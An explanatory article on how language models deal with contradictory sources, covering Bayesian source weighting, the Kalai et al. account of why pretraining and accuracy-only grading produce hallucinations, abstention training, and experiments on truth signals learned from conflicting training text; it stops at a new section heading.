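# How language models handle contradictory sources: assessing truth and producing plausible text

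## What it would take to assess truth rather than continue text

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to look things up, often with attached documents or a web search, and the sources sometimes disagree. Two web pages may give different dates, or a page may contradict what the model learned in training. Researchers call these disagreements knowledge conflicts. In their survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) trace the subject to work on question-answering systems around 2021. It has drawn much more attention since large models arrived.

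A person who wants to know which page is right has to judge the sources, whereas a language model continues text. Much of what people write is true, so a plausible continuation is often true as well, but it can also be false.

### How a model produces an answer

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. To take an example from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), a model will probably continue "The capital of Hungary is" with "Budapest". The software can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, in which case the same question may get different answers on different tries. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of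 the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

Those probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers inside it) so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is called a base model. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with another question, as a page of exam questions would.

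Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions paired with good responses. Then they usually have the model write responses, score them with a system built from human preferences, and adjust the weights towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier model. Each score applies to a single response. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that, without the penalty, a model would therefore score highest by putting all its probability on the best-scoring response.

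A model's stored knowledge is what it learned in training and can produce without being given a document. This knowledge is held in the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Context is everything the model receives at the time of the question: instructions, the conversation so far, attached documents and search results. In retrieval, software searches the web or another collection and adds the passages it finds to the context before the model answers. A model whose training ended in 2025 has Argentina stored as the men's football world champions, even after a search returns a report that Spain beat Argentina in the 2026 final. Both the old fact and the new one then affect which token comes next.

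### A likely sentence and a true claim

Bananas are the standard example of the gap between text and the world. Language models tend to describe them as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow. The model may have learned writers' habits perfectly well, but those habits are a poor guide to the color of fruit.

A model also splits its probability among different wordings of a claim. "Heads" and "the coin landed on heads" make the same claim, so neither string's probability is the probability of the claim.

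Post-training adds a complication, which Wagner and Abend explain with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A base model continuing a story about a toss will produce "heads" about as often as writers do, which need not be 70%. A model trained to give correct answers should produce "heads" every time, because that guess is most often right. Wagner and Abend conclude that users who want the probability of an event should ask the model to state it, instead of reading it off the token probabilities. They concede that stated probabilities are often wrong too, but argue that a token probability doesn't estimate the probability of the event, so calling a high one "overconfident" is a category mistake. Not everyone in the field accepts this, and plenty of published work treats token probabilities as confidence.

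Whichever number is used, the test is calibration. A model is calibrated if about 80% of the answers it gives a probability of 80% turn out to be right, and likewise at every other level. But a model can be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example if it answers 50% to every question in a set of yes-or-no questions where half the answers are yes.

### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

Xu and colleagues sort knowledge conflicts by where the contradicting claims are.

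A context-memory conflict occurs when the context contradicts the model's stored knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues produce one by telling a model that the capital of Poland is London and then asking for the capital of Poland. Real conflicts commonly arise because the stored fact is out of date or because someone has planted a falsehood in the document. The model should follow the document in the first case but not in the second, so a rule of always trusting the context, or always trusting memory, fails in one of them.

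An inter-context conflict is a contradiction between pieces of the context. For example, a search for a company's chief executive might return one article written before a new one took over and another written after. Such conflicts are common on the web. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues (2024) that a quarter of unambiguous factual questions typed into Google returned conflicting evidence.

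In an intra-memory conflict, a model's stored knowledge is inconsistent. The model might give one birth year for a minor composer when asked "When was she born?" and another when asked "What is her year of birth?", even with no document in the prompt. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes this mainly to conflicting information in the training data. Xu and colleagues add two further causes: random sampling of tokens, and editing single facts in a trained model, which can leave related facts unchanged.

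### Assessing truth as several abilities

Suppose a user asks whether a bridge opened in 1931 or 1932 and attaches three documents. One comes from a county archive that is right about such dates 90% of the time, and it gives 1931. The other two come from travel sites that are each right 60% of the time, and both give 1932. What would a model have to do to handle this well?

To assess truth, a model would have to notice that the documents conflict and identify the better source. An experimenter can test both by asking the model directly. The better source would also have to influence the answer, which direct questions can't test. For that, the experimenter has to write pairs of prompts that differ in only one feature, such as whether the same text is labeled "county archive" or "travel site", and measure how much the answer changes. The model should also attach a calibrated probability to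 its answer, and checking the calibration takes many questions. Finally, the model should tell the user that the sources disagree and what each one says.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail the next. It could name the archive as the best source when asked and still answer 1932, because that date appears twice. It could answer 1931 only because the archive came first in the prompt. Or it could answer 1931 for good reasons but not tell the user that the sources disagree.

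Researchers have divided the task this way for some years. *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2023) tested separately whether models could detect a conflict, identify the conflicting passage, and give a distinct answer for each side. The models of that time detected conflicts well but struggled with the other two tasks. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, divide the task differently. In separate trials on the same problems, they measure how often a model solves a problem unaided, how often it judges a proposed answer correctly, and how often it adopts a right or a wrong proposal. In one example, the problem is 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, and a calculator reports 137. Measuring these separately matters because models often adopted answers that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

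Researchers can also test whether a model notices a contradiction without asking it anything. They can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. The probe might learn, for instance, to separate prompts that contain a contradiction from prompts that do not. If it succeeds on new prompts, the activations carry that information, though the model may not use it. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a closely related method to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and found strong signals of conflict in its activations. Yet the model correctly answered only 24.8% of the problems where the conflict lay in a chain of reasoning.

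### What a perfect reasoner would answer

For the bridge there is an exact answer to compare a model with, given the stated reliabilities. It comes from Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and the rule is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the report if 1931 is right ÷ chance of the report if 1932 is right)

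If the bridge opened in 1931, the archive gives 1931 with probability 0.9. If it opened in 1932, the archive gives 1931 only when it errs, with probability 0.1. The archive's report therefore multiplies the odds for 1931 by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. In general, with two possible answers, a source of reliability r contributes a factor of r / (1 − r). Each travel site contributes 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in favour of 1932. If the two dates start out equally likely and the sources err independently, the odds for 1931 are

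1 × 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1,

or 80%. A majority vote would have picked 1932.

Suppose the second travel site copied the first. It would have reported the same year whatever the truth was, so its report adds no evidence, and the odds for 1931 are 9 / 1.5 = 6 to 1, or 86%. The difference between copies and independent reports is small with two sites, but with six it changes which year is more likely. Six independent travel sites multiply the odds for 1932 by about 11.4 and bring 1931 down to 44%, while one site and five copies leave it at 86%. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) notes that the newsroom two-source rule also counts independent sources rather than publications.

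Many researchers take logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition. The archive adds 2.20 and each independent travel site subtracts 0.41, for a total of 1.39, the logarithm of 4. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) sets out that a report adds the same amount on this scale whatever the starting odds, and that its source's reliability caps that amount. A 90% reliable source like the archive can't multiply the odds by more than 9, however emphatic its wording.

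Stored knowledge sets the starting odds. If it favoured 1932 by 3 to 1 before any document arrived, the same three independent reports would leave the odds at 4 to 3 for 1931, or 57%. Bayes' rule counts the starting odds once, at full weight, whereas the models that Kawada and Kellis measured on arithmetic gave theirs between 0.20 and 0.65 of full weight. If the stored knowledge came from the same pages that a search then returns, those pages are not new evidence, and any reasoner who treats them as new counts them twice.

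The number of possible answers affects how much a source's answer should count. With four options, and errors spread evenly over the three wrong ones, the factor for a source's answer against any other answer becomes 3r / (1 − r), the benchmark in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026). A source that is right 25% of the time is then no better than chance and has a factor of 1, though two models in that work still moved towards its answer. With four possible years in the bridge example, the archive's factor rises to 27 and each travel site's to 4.5. The ratio in favour of 1931 over the travel sites' year is then only 27 / (4.5 × 4.5) = 1.33, and the probability of 1931 falls from 80% to 55%. Two independent sources that agree when each could have been wrong in three ways are decent evidence, even if each is weak alone. This no longer holds if one mistake is common, for example because an old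 guidebook misprinted the date.

Sources are seldom fully independent or exact copies of each other. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculate how much agreeing reports are worth between these extremes, assuming each report is right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are unrelated. They are worth 1.70 if the correlation between any two reports being right is 0.3, 1.27 if it is 0.6, and one if the reports are copies. Counting each source once therefore discards evidence unless its reports are copies.

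The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that a novice facing experts who disagree should not just go by how many hold each view, partly because a follower's agreement adds nothing to the leader's opinion. *When experts disagree* (2006) replies that this principle is not true in general. The arithmetic allows for this, because a follower's agreement adds evidence if the follower is more likely to repeat true claims than false ones. If the second travel site reprints 60% of the first site's correct dates and 50% of its wrong ones, its agreement multiplies the odds for 1931 by 1.2, bringing them to 5 to 1.

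All of this requires a reliability figure for each source. Shao and colleagues state these figures in the prompt, so every test item has an exact answer. Real web pages don't come with such figures, so a model has to estimate them from the publisher, the date and the content. An experimenter who uses real pages can usually check only whether the answer moved in the right direction.

### Conflicts with no single winner

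The calculation also assumes that exactly one answer is right, which is often false. A search for George Washington's occupation may return pages about the first president of the United States and a jazz trombonist born in 1907, and both pages are accurate. Such ambiguity is common. Liu and Roth cite Min and colleagues (2020), who found that more than half of a set of naturally occurring questions were ambiguous. People also disagree about whether animals should have legal rights because their values differ, and a reliability score can't settle that. Two diagnoses can appear to conflict because one names a syndrome and the other names the specific germ causing it.

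Liu and Roth argue that systems should respond according to the type of conflict, by asking a clarifying question when there is ambiguity, reasoning over the evidence when facts contradict, and giving a balanced account when opinions differ. Yang and colleagues divide their test set of 5,781 conflicts into six types along similar lines. They score three types on whether the answer is right and three on how evenly a summary draws on the sources. Facts that change over time don't fit neatly into either group. "Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services" and "Matt Garman runs Amazon Web Services" were each true when written. Yang and colleagues count such cases among those with one right answer, which is fair if the question specifies a date. If it doesn't, the useful reply gives both names and says when each was correct.

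## Why training for likely text produces confident errors

Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. For an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three tries it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

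Kalai and two of the three co-authors worked at OpenAI. The four argue that pretraining makes some errors of this kind unavoidable in a base model, even if every sentence in the training data is true. Post-training could correct these errors, but the tests developers use to compare models reward guessing.

### The Is-It-Valid problem

In the first half of their argument, Kalai and colleagues compare writing text with judging it. They divide all the plausible texts of some kind, such as statements of people's birthdays, into valid texts and errors. They then define a test, called the Is-It-Valid problem, in which the test-taker must decide whether each item is valid. Half of the items come from the distribution that produced the training data, which they assume contains only valid texts. The other half are errors picked uniformly at random.

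Any language model can take the test, because it gives every text a probability. Let |V| be the number of valid texts and |E| the number of errors. The rule is to call a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and to call it an error otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that the rule gets wrong. The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

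If one person's birthday never appears in the training data, a model with no information about it gives each date a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the rule classifies every date as an error. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half the test. The misclassification rate is 50%, δ is zero, and the bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. A model that picks a date at random is wrong 364 times in 365, which is also 99.7%.

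The proof treats the two kinds of misclassification separately. An error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Valid texts below the threshold have a total probability in the training distribution that is twice their share of the test. If δ is small, the model gives everything below the threshold about the same total probability as the training distribution gives those valid texts. There are at most |V| valid texts there, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|E|, so their combined probability is at most |V|/|E| and the rest of the total goes to errors.

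So the result depends heavily on δ being small, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If a model gave too little total probability to the texts above the threshold, raising all their probabilities by the same factor would make the training data more likely, which is what pretraining optimizes for. The argument requires a model flexible enough to make this adjustment, but not a particular architecture or even a model that writes one token at a time.

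### How a calibrated model can state falsehoods

Tests broadly support the claim that base models have a small δ, which is a weak form of calibration. A calibrated model can still state falsehoods. A calibrated weather forecaster who is unsure says "30% chance of rain", but the base model in the birthday example doesn't report its probability, even though it is just as well calibrated, with 1/365 on every date. The software draws one date, and the model writes it in the same form as it would write Einstein's birthday, so the reader can't see that the other dates were equally likely.

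The model could avoid the error by always writing "I don't know". But if 90% of the training texts on the subject state a date, doing so would make δ 0.9, and pretraining would push the model back towards stating dates.

Cleaner data would not solve this, because the proof already assumes that the training data contain no errors. The errors come from what the data leave out. Simply adding documents in which people admit ignorance would not help either, because a writer's "I don't know" reflects gaps in the writer's knowledge, which differ from the model's. Real training data do contain falsehoods, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher than the bound.

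### Facts that appear once

For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues turn the bound into something one could estimate by counting. Their singleton rate is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. With probability of at least 99%, the error rate on birthdays satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

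If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound depends on the amount of data. With δ at zero, it is 19% for a billion examples but only 8% for a million.

The model may well have learned the birthdays that appeared once in its training data. Its errors come mainly from questions about people whose birthdays never appeared, and the number of birthdays that appeared once can be used to estimate how many such people there are. The method goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training data are of people whose birthdays appear only once, about 20% of birthday questions will be about people missing from the data, provided that users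 ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. Kalai and colleagues admit that this assumption is unrealistic and expect more errors where it fails.

The bound doesn't cover facts that appear many times, and models rarely get a country's capital wrong. However, they often invent book and article references, which also tend to appear in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a poor model may cause these errors, as it does when a model miscounts letters because it reads tokens instead of letters. The Is-It-Valid bound covers poor models too. For example, an older type of model that sees only the previous two words can't tell whether "completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind". If the sentence is equally likely to start with "She" or "He", the model must be wrong at least half the time.

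### Is hallucination inevitable?

A model that makes no errors must have a large δ on facts like these, but giving up calibration is not enough to prevent errors. Das and Srivastava (2026) show this in *Innovation*, using an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala (2024). They use "innovation" to mean how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data. A model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated, and more training data alone can't prevent this.

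That result rests on the strong assumption that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. This fits birthdays well, but not a sum the model can work out without having seen it, or a conclusion that follows from two facts it has learned. The framework also doesn't account for meaning. A "fact" is any statement that the source of the training data could produce, so if that source is Wikipedia, its mistakes count as facts.

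Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly, in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, that no model of any kind can be free of hallucination. One of their proofs lists all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the truth so that the first model is wrong on the first question, the second on the second, and so on. Another uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program will ever stop. Turing proved that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program, so any model that always answers yes or no will be wrong about infinitely many programs.

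OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the company's research, replies that hallucinations are not inevitable "because language models can abstain when uncertain". Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers what it can using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The reply is right about the halting proof, which allows only yes or no as outputs. The first proof counts "I don't know" as wrong because it isn't the right answer. Both proofs show that no model can answer every question correctly, but not that a model must state falsehoods. A system that abstains on nearly everything isn't much use, so the practical question is how many errors a model can avoid while still answering most of what it knows.

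### How grading rewards a guess

Post-training is supposed to teach a model when to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues also argue that the usual scoring works against this. Suppose a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, the guess earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Under this scoring, guessing is the better choice whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

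The remedy is an old one from school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT: take points off for wrong answers. If t is the confidence above which a model should answer, the penalty is t/(1 − t), and a guess with probability p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 paper misprints it as 2). The 30% guess now scores an average of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model does better to abstain, while an 80% guess still scores an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

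Two OpenAI models show how much the choice of score can matter. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of the work that appeared in *Nature*, ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a 1-point penalty, per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
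| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

Kalai and colleagues also want the penalty for wrong answers stated in the question, a format they call an open rubric. A wrong answer about an elevator's weight limit matters more than one about an acronym, so no single penalty suits every use. If the question states the penalty, one model can do well under each penalty by adjusting how often it abstains.

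They tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring this precaution lowered accuracy for all four, in Grok 4's case from 49% to 36%, so a developer chasing accuracy would drop it. With the rubric stated, it raised every model's score at every penalty. (When the penalty was zero, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining.)

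The experiment doesn't test whether leaderboards caused the guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers choose data, methods and models based on leaderboard scores, which is plausible, but they did not train one model under each kind of scoring and compare the results.

### Attempts to change the incentive

Other researchers have changed the reward during training. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had rarely abstained, abstained on 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA, mostly ones it would otherwise have got wrong. Abstaining on every question would earn the full reward, so the training also penalises drift from the original model. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models*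 (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without severely damaging performance, particularly in larger models.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) rejects the incentive account and argues that hallucination comes from the architecture. It claims that a model has no representation of what it knows, so no reward can teach it when to abstain, and only an outside checker can stop false answers. Ackermann and Emanuilov built a checker that compares each claim with a structured database and blocks those that fail. Their system shows that a checker with the answers is useful, but it doesn't show that a model without one can learn nothing about its own errors. The Qwen3-8B results bear on this point, because a model with no usable signal should have abstained at the same rate whether its answer would have been right or wrong.

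Still, a model can abstain more often without weighing the odds that its answer is correct. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of small open models with the stated thresholds of Kalai and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. The models were responding to the wording and ignoring the number. Even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, they barely applied the threshold.

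Training helped only partly. Moon trained one of the models, OLMo 3 7B, to abstain according to the threshold. It answered 31% of questions at t = 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3, which it had not seen in training. It selected questions no better than a method based on other models' accuracy, so it had probably learned which questions are hard in general. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, showed some knowledge of its own limits. Moon tested no frontier models. The four in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four were still so overconfident that they would have scored higher by never answering.

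Major benchmarks have been slow to change. Kalai and colleagues examined ten from June 2025 leaderboards, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might give some, though possibly less than it gives a fair answer containing factual errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (September 2026) found that none of the four benchmarks it examined rewarded abstaining. Anthropic has made a small change by including a "net score" in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. This score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing is worthwhile only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

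### When a document supplies the answer

The once-seen-fact bound is about gaps in stored knowledge. If a search returns an obituary with the person's date of birth, the model no longer has to guess, and the bound gives no reason to expect an error. If two obituaries disagree, the theory doesn't predict which one the model will follow or how much each will affect its answer. Kalai and colleagues extend the Is-It-Valid theorem to prompts, which could include documents, but the theorem bounds the overall error rate and doesn't describe how a model uses the documents' contents.

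The grading argument does apply to contradictory sources. In the bridge example, the archive and the two travel sites left an 80% probability that the bridge opened in 1931. Under right-or-wrong scoring, answering "1931" earns 0.8 points on average, and telling the user that two of the three sources disagree earns nothing extra. With a confidence threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so answering "1931" earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 points on average, and the model should decline to name a year.

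## How models learn from text that contradicts itself

The web pages in a model's training data also disagree with each other about dates, people and medicine, and pretraining rewards the model for predicting all of their text, whether it is true or false. Telling true statements from false ones can still help with prediction, because a writer who gets one thing wrong will often get the next thing wrong too. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say that the Earth is flat.

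In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. They looked for evidence of it in 2,913 news articles with 71,274 mentions of events that annotators had marked as certainly true or certainly false. Only 2.1% of the mentions were false, but two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because a "false" event in labels of this kind is usually one that the article itself says did not happen, and an accurate article can contain several.

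### A toy world of true and false pairs

The better evidence comes from Ravfogel and colleagues, who trained models on artificial texts they could fully control. Each text has four tokens: a subject, its attribute, a second subject and its attribute. An English equivalent would be "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise, a program draws both at random.

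Suppose ρ is 0.8 and there are a great many possible attributes. A model that has learned every fact but ignores the first pair can do no better than give "British" a probability of 80% every time. A model that checks the first pair can give "British" almost 100% after "Paris", and spread its probability over all the attributes after "Lima". The second model predicts better, by an average of

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

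bits per text. This comes to 0.72 bits when ρ is 0.8. It peaks at 1 bit when half the texts are true and falls to 0.08 bits when 99% are. Nobody has to label anything as true or false, since the whole incentive comes from predicting the last token.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer model on 512 subjects with ρ at 0.99. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of training texts. At that point, it gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 even when the first pair was false. Around batch 7,500, after about a million examples, a linear probe suddenly became able to separate true texts from false ones. At roughly the same time, the model stopped predicting a correct attribute after a false one. This second stage came later when false texts were rarer. It still occurred when only one text in 1,000 was false, but not when every text was true.

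A simplified version of the model shows how the check can work. The model has learned to turn "capital of France" into numbers that stand for "Paris", and the word "Paris" contributes roughly the opposite numbers. If the text is true, the two largely cancel and leave a short vector (a list of small numbers). If the text has "Lima" instead, much less cancels and the vector is longer. Normalisation then rescales every vector to the same length, which magnifies the prediction of "British" after a true pair and shrinks it after a false one. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without normalisation no linear probe could separate the two cases at the first attribute.

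In this world, "true" only means that the attribute usually follows the subject. If 99% of the texts gave Lima as the capital of France, the same check would flag "Paris" as an error. The check also needs a memorised fact to compare with, so it can't help with the birthdays that never appeared in training.

The same two stages appeared when Ravfogel and colleagues trained small models of two to nine layers on English sentences. However, they had paired true sentences with true ones and false with false, so this doesn't show that ordinary text has enough of that pattern to produce the two stages. In Llama-3-8B, which was trained on ordinary text, putting two false sentences before an incomplete sentence, instead of two true ones, cut the probability of the correct completion by a factor of 4.55. The hypothesis predicts this, but so does the simpler idea that a model continues whatever pattern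 is in its prompt. Linear probes also find a truth signal in large models, though Ravfogel and colleagues think it unlikely that exactly the same mechanism produces it.

### When errors follow a rule

Errors in the toy world are random, whereas real errors often repeat. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how much this difference matters by training small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version the errors were random, and in another each type of problem had a single false rule that produced all its errors.

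Earlier work usually compared the probability of the correct solution with that of one wrong solution. This makes models look better than they are. Suppose half the training solutions are correct and the rest are split evenly among ten different errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct solution 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct one is more probable in every comparison. Krestnikov instead added up the probabilities of all the wrong solutions that the program could have written. On this measure, the correct solution gets exactly 50% from a model that copies frequencies.

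In a model with 86 million parameters (weights), the correct solution's share was 59.0% when the errors were random and 48.8% when they followed a consistent false rule. The second figure was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. If the correct solution had been compared with one wrong solution at a time, it would have won 87.4% of the time against random errors. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth in this experiment, although the measure tends to give low values for them.

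Frequency mattered a great deal when the errors were consistent. When the false rule supplied 60% of the solutions, the false solution was more probable in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it was more probable in 90%. Random errors had less influence than expected from their frequency. With four random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still had a share of 36%, compared with the 20% expected from its frequency.

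Krestnikov also trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on errors that depended on a digit in the problem, a pattern they could learn. The correct share fell to between 43% and 45%, compared with 55% to 57% for random errors. Part of that drop may be because these models learned the arithmetic less well. One false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a problem, was an exception to the main result, with a correct share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this. He has also withdrawn an earlier claim that models filter out a false system more strongly when its description is longer.

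### How a model stores two versions

A model trained on two versions of a fact can keep both. To find where the versions compete, *Where Knowledge Collides* further trained four small models on biographies of 2,000 fictional people. Half the people had two biographies that disagreed on one detail, such as the person's university. The study also trained a "clean" copy of each model without the second biographies.

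A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can read a provisional next-word prediction after each one. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, confidence in the next word rose at the same pace in the conflicted and clean copies until layer 40. It then rose to near certainty in the clean copy but fell in the conflicted copy as competing words gained probability. In the other three models, the two copies also diverged late.

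The researchers then tried to switch the answer from one version to the other. Copying the output of a single attention layer from the clean copy into the conflicted one switched the answer in 21% to 67% of cases, depending on the model. Attention layers consist of heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. Choosing heads from several layers worked better. Amplifying the 30 heads that contributed most to the version the model had not given switched the answer in 84% to 99% of cases, and in 48% to 78% of cases when the conflict was about real people and events.

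No small group of attention heads seems to determine which version a model gives across different conflicts. When the researchers intervened on heads that recurred in at least half of the cases, they switched at most 52% of answers about fictional people and 29% of answers about real subjects. They suggest that separate circuits recall the two versions, and that the wording of the prompt affects which signal is stronger. This would explain how a model can give two different birth years for a composer when the user rephrases the question, but it would not make the model favor the correct year. The experiment can't test whether models favor the correct answer about its fictional people, since neither university given for each person is true.

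### Learning from sources that proved reliable

A model could do better than follow the most common version if it learned more from some kinds of text than from others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B (training it further) on conflicting biographies of 1,000 fictional people, with each version in its own style. Afterwards, the model gave the newspaper version a higher probability than the novel version 63.9% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. It gave the correctly spelled version a higher probability than the poorly spelled one 59.5% of the time.

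Li and colleagues suspected that newspapers had an advantage because they agree with other text more often than novels do. They tested this with two groups of made-up newspaper names. For some people, other biographies supported one group's version over the other's by nine to one. For other people, the model saw only one biography from each group, and it still favoured the group that had agreed with the majority elsewhere. The same method could reverse the advantage of newspaper style over novels. The model had learned to favour features that signal agreement with other text, which is useful only when most of the text is right.

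In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people random aliases. They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open model, on definitions of the aliases ("xyz is Cleopatra") and on questions with answers ("What did xyz do? Queen"). Each definition started with one of two random, meaningless strings. Definitions with the first string always matched the answers, and definitions with the second never did.

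In a second stage, the model trained only on definitions of new aliases. Afterward, it answered questions about an alias better if the definition had included the reliable string. Both kinds of definition were equally easy to predict, so nothing in the second stage rewarded this difference. It arose because the first stage had changed how the model learned.

The effect was small and became noticeable only in models with at least 1 billion parameters. When the strings matched reliability 95% of the time, the model absorbed wrong definitions with the good string more than correct definitions with the bad one, so a source with a good record could pass on its mistakes. When asked directly who an alias was, the model did even better on definitions that started with a string it had never seen before, a result that remains unexplained.

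A much larger model learned something similar more reliably. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on conflicting descriptions of 60 chatbots from two fictional news outlets. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included unattributed text that supported one outlet or the other. When this text supported an outlet called TechNews 75% of the time, the model gave TechNews's description for 92% of the remaining chatbots. At 90% support, it did so for all of them.

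The addresses of real web pages indicate their source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way matched the average test scores of one trained normally on 50% more data. Putting a domain name at the start of a prompt also affected the answers. The model answered 60.9% of a set of common-sense questions correctly after the name of a trivia site, factmonster.com, but 53.6% after boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts. Tests with scrambled addresses suggested that the names help mainly by grouping pages from the same source.

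Other labels may not help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that full web addresses sped up training, but that quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that training with labels made models worse at inferring the hidden properties of a text from a short extract.

None of these pretraining experiments tested whether the model learned true claims in preference to false ones. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) did not test this either. When seven-eighths of its training text was junk, a model stored as little as a twentieth of the useful knowledge it stored without the junk. Marking the useful texts with a special token raised this to half. But the junk consisted of facts that hardly ever recurred, so the model could have learned to recognize useful text without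 learning anything about accuracy.

### Training on documents that assert a falsehood

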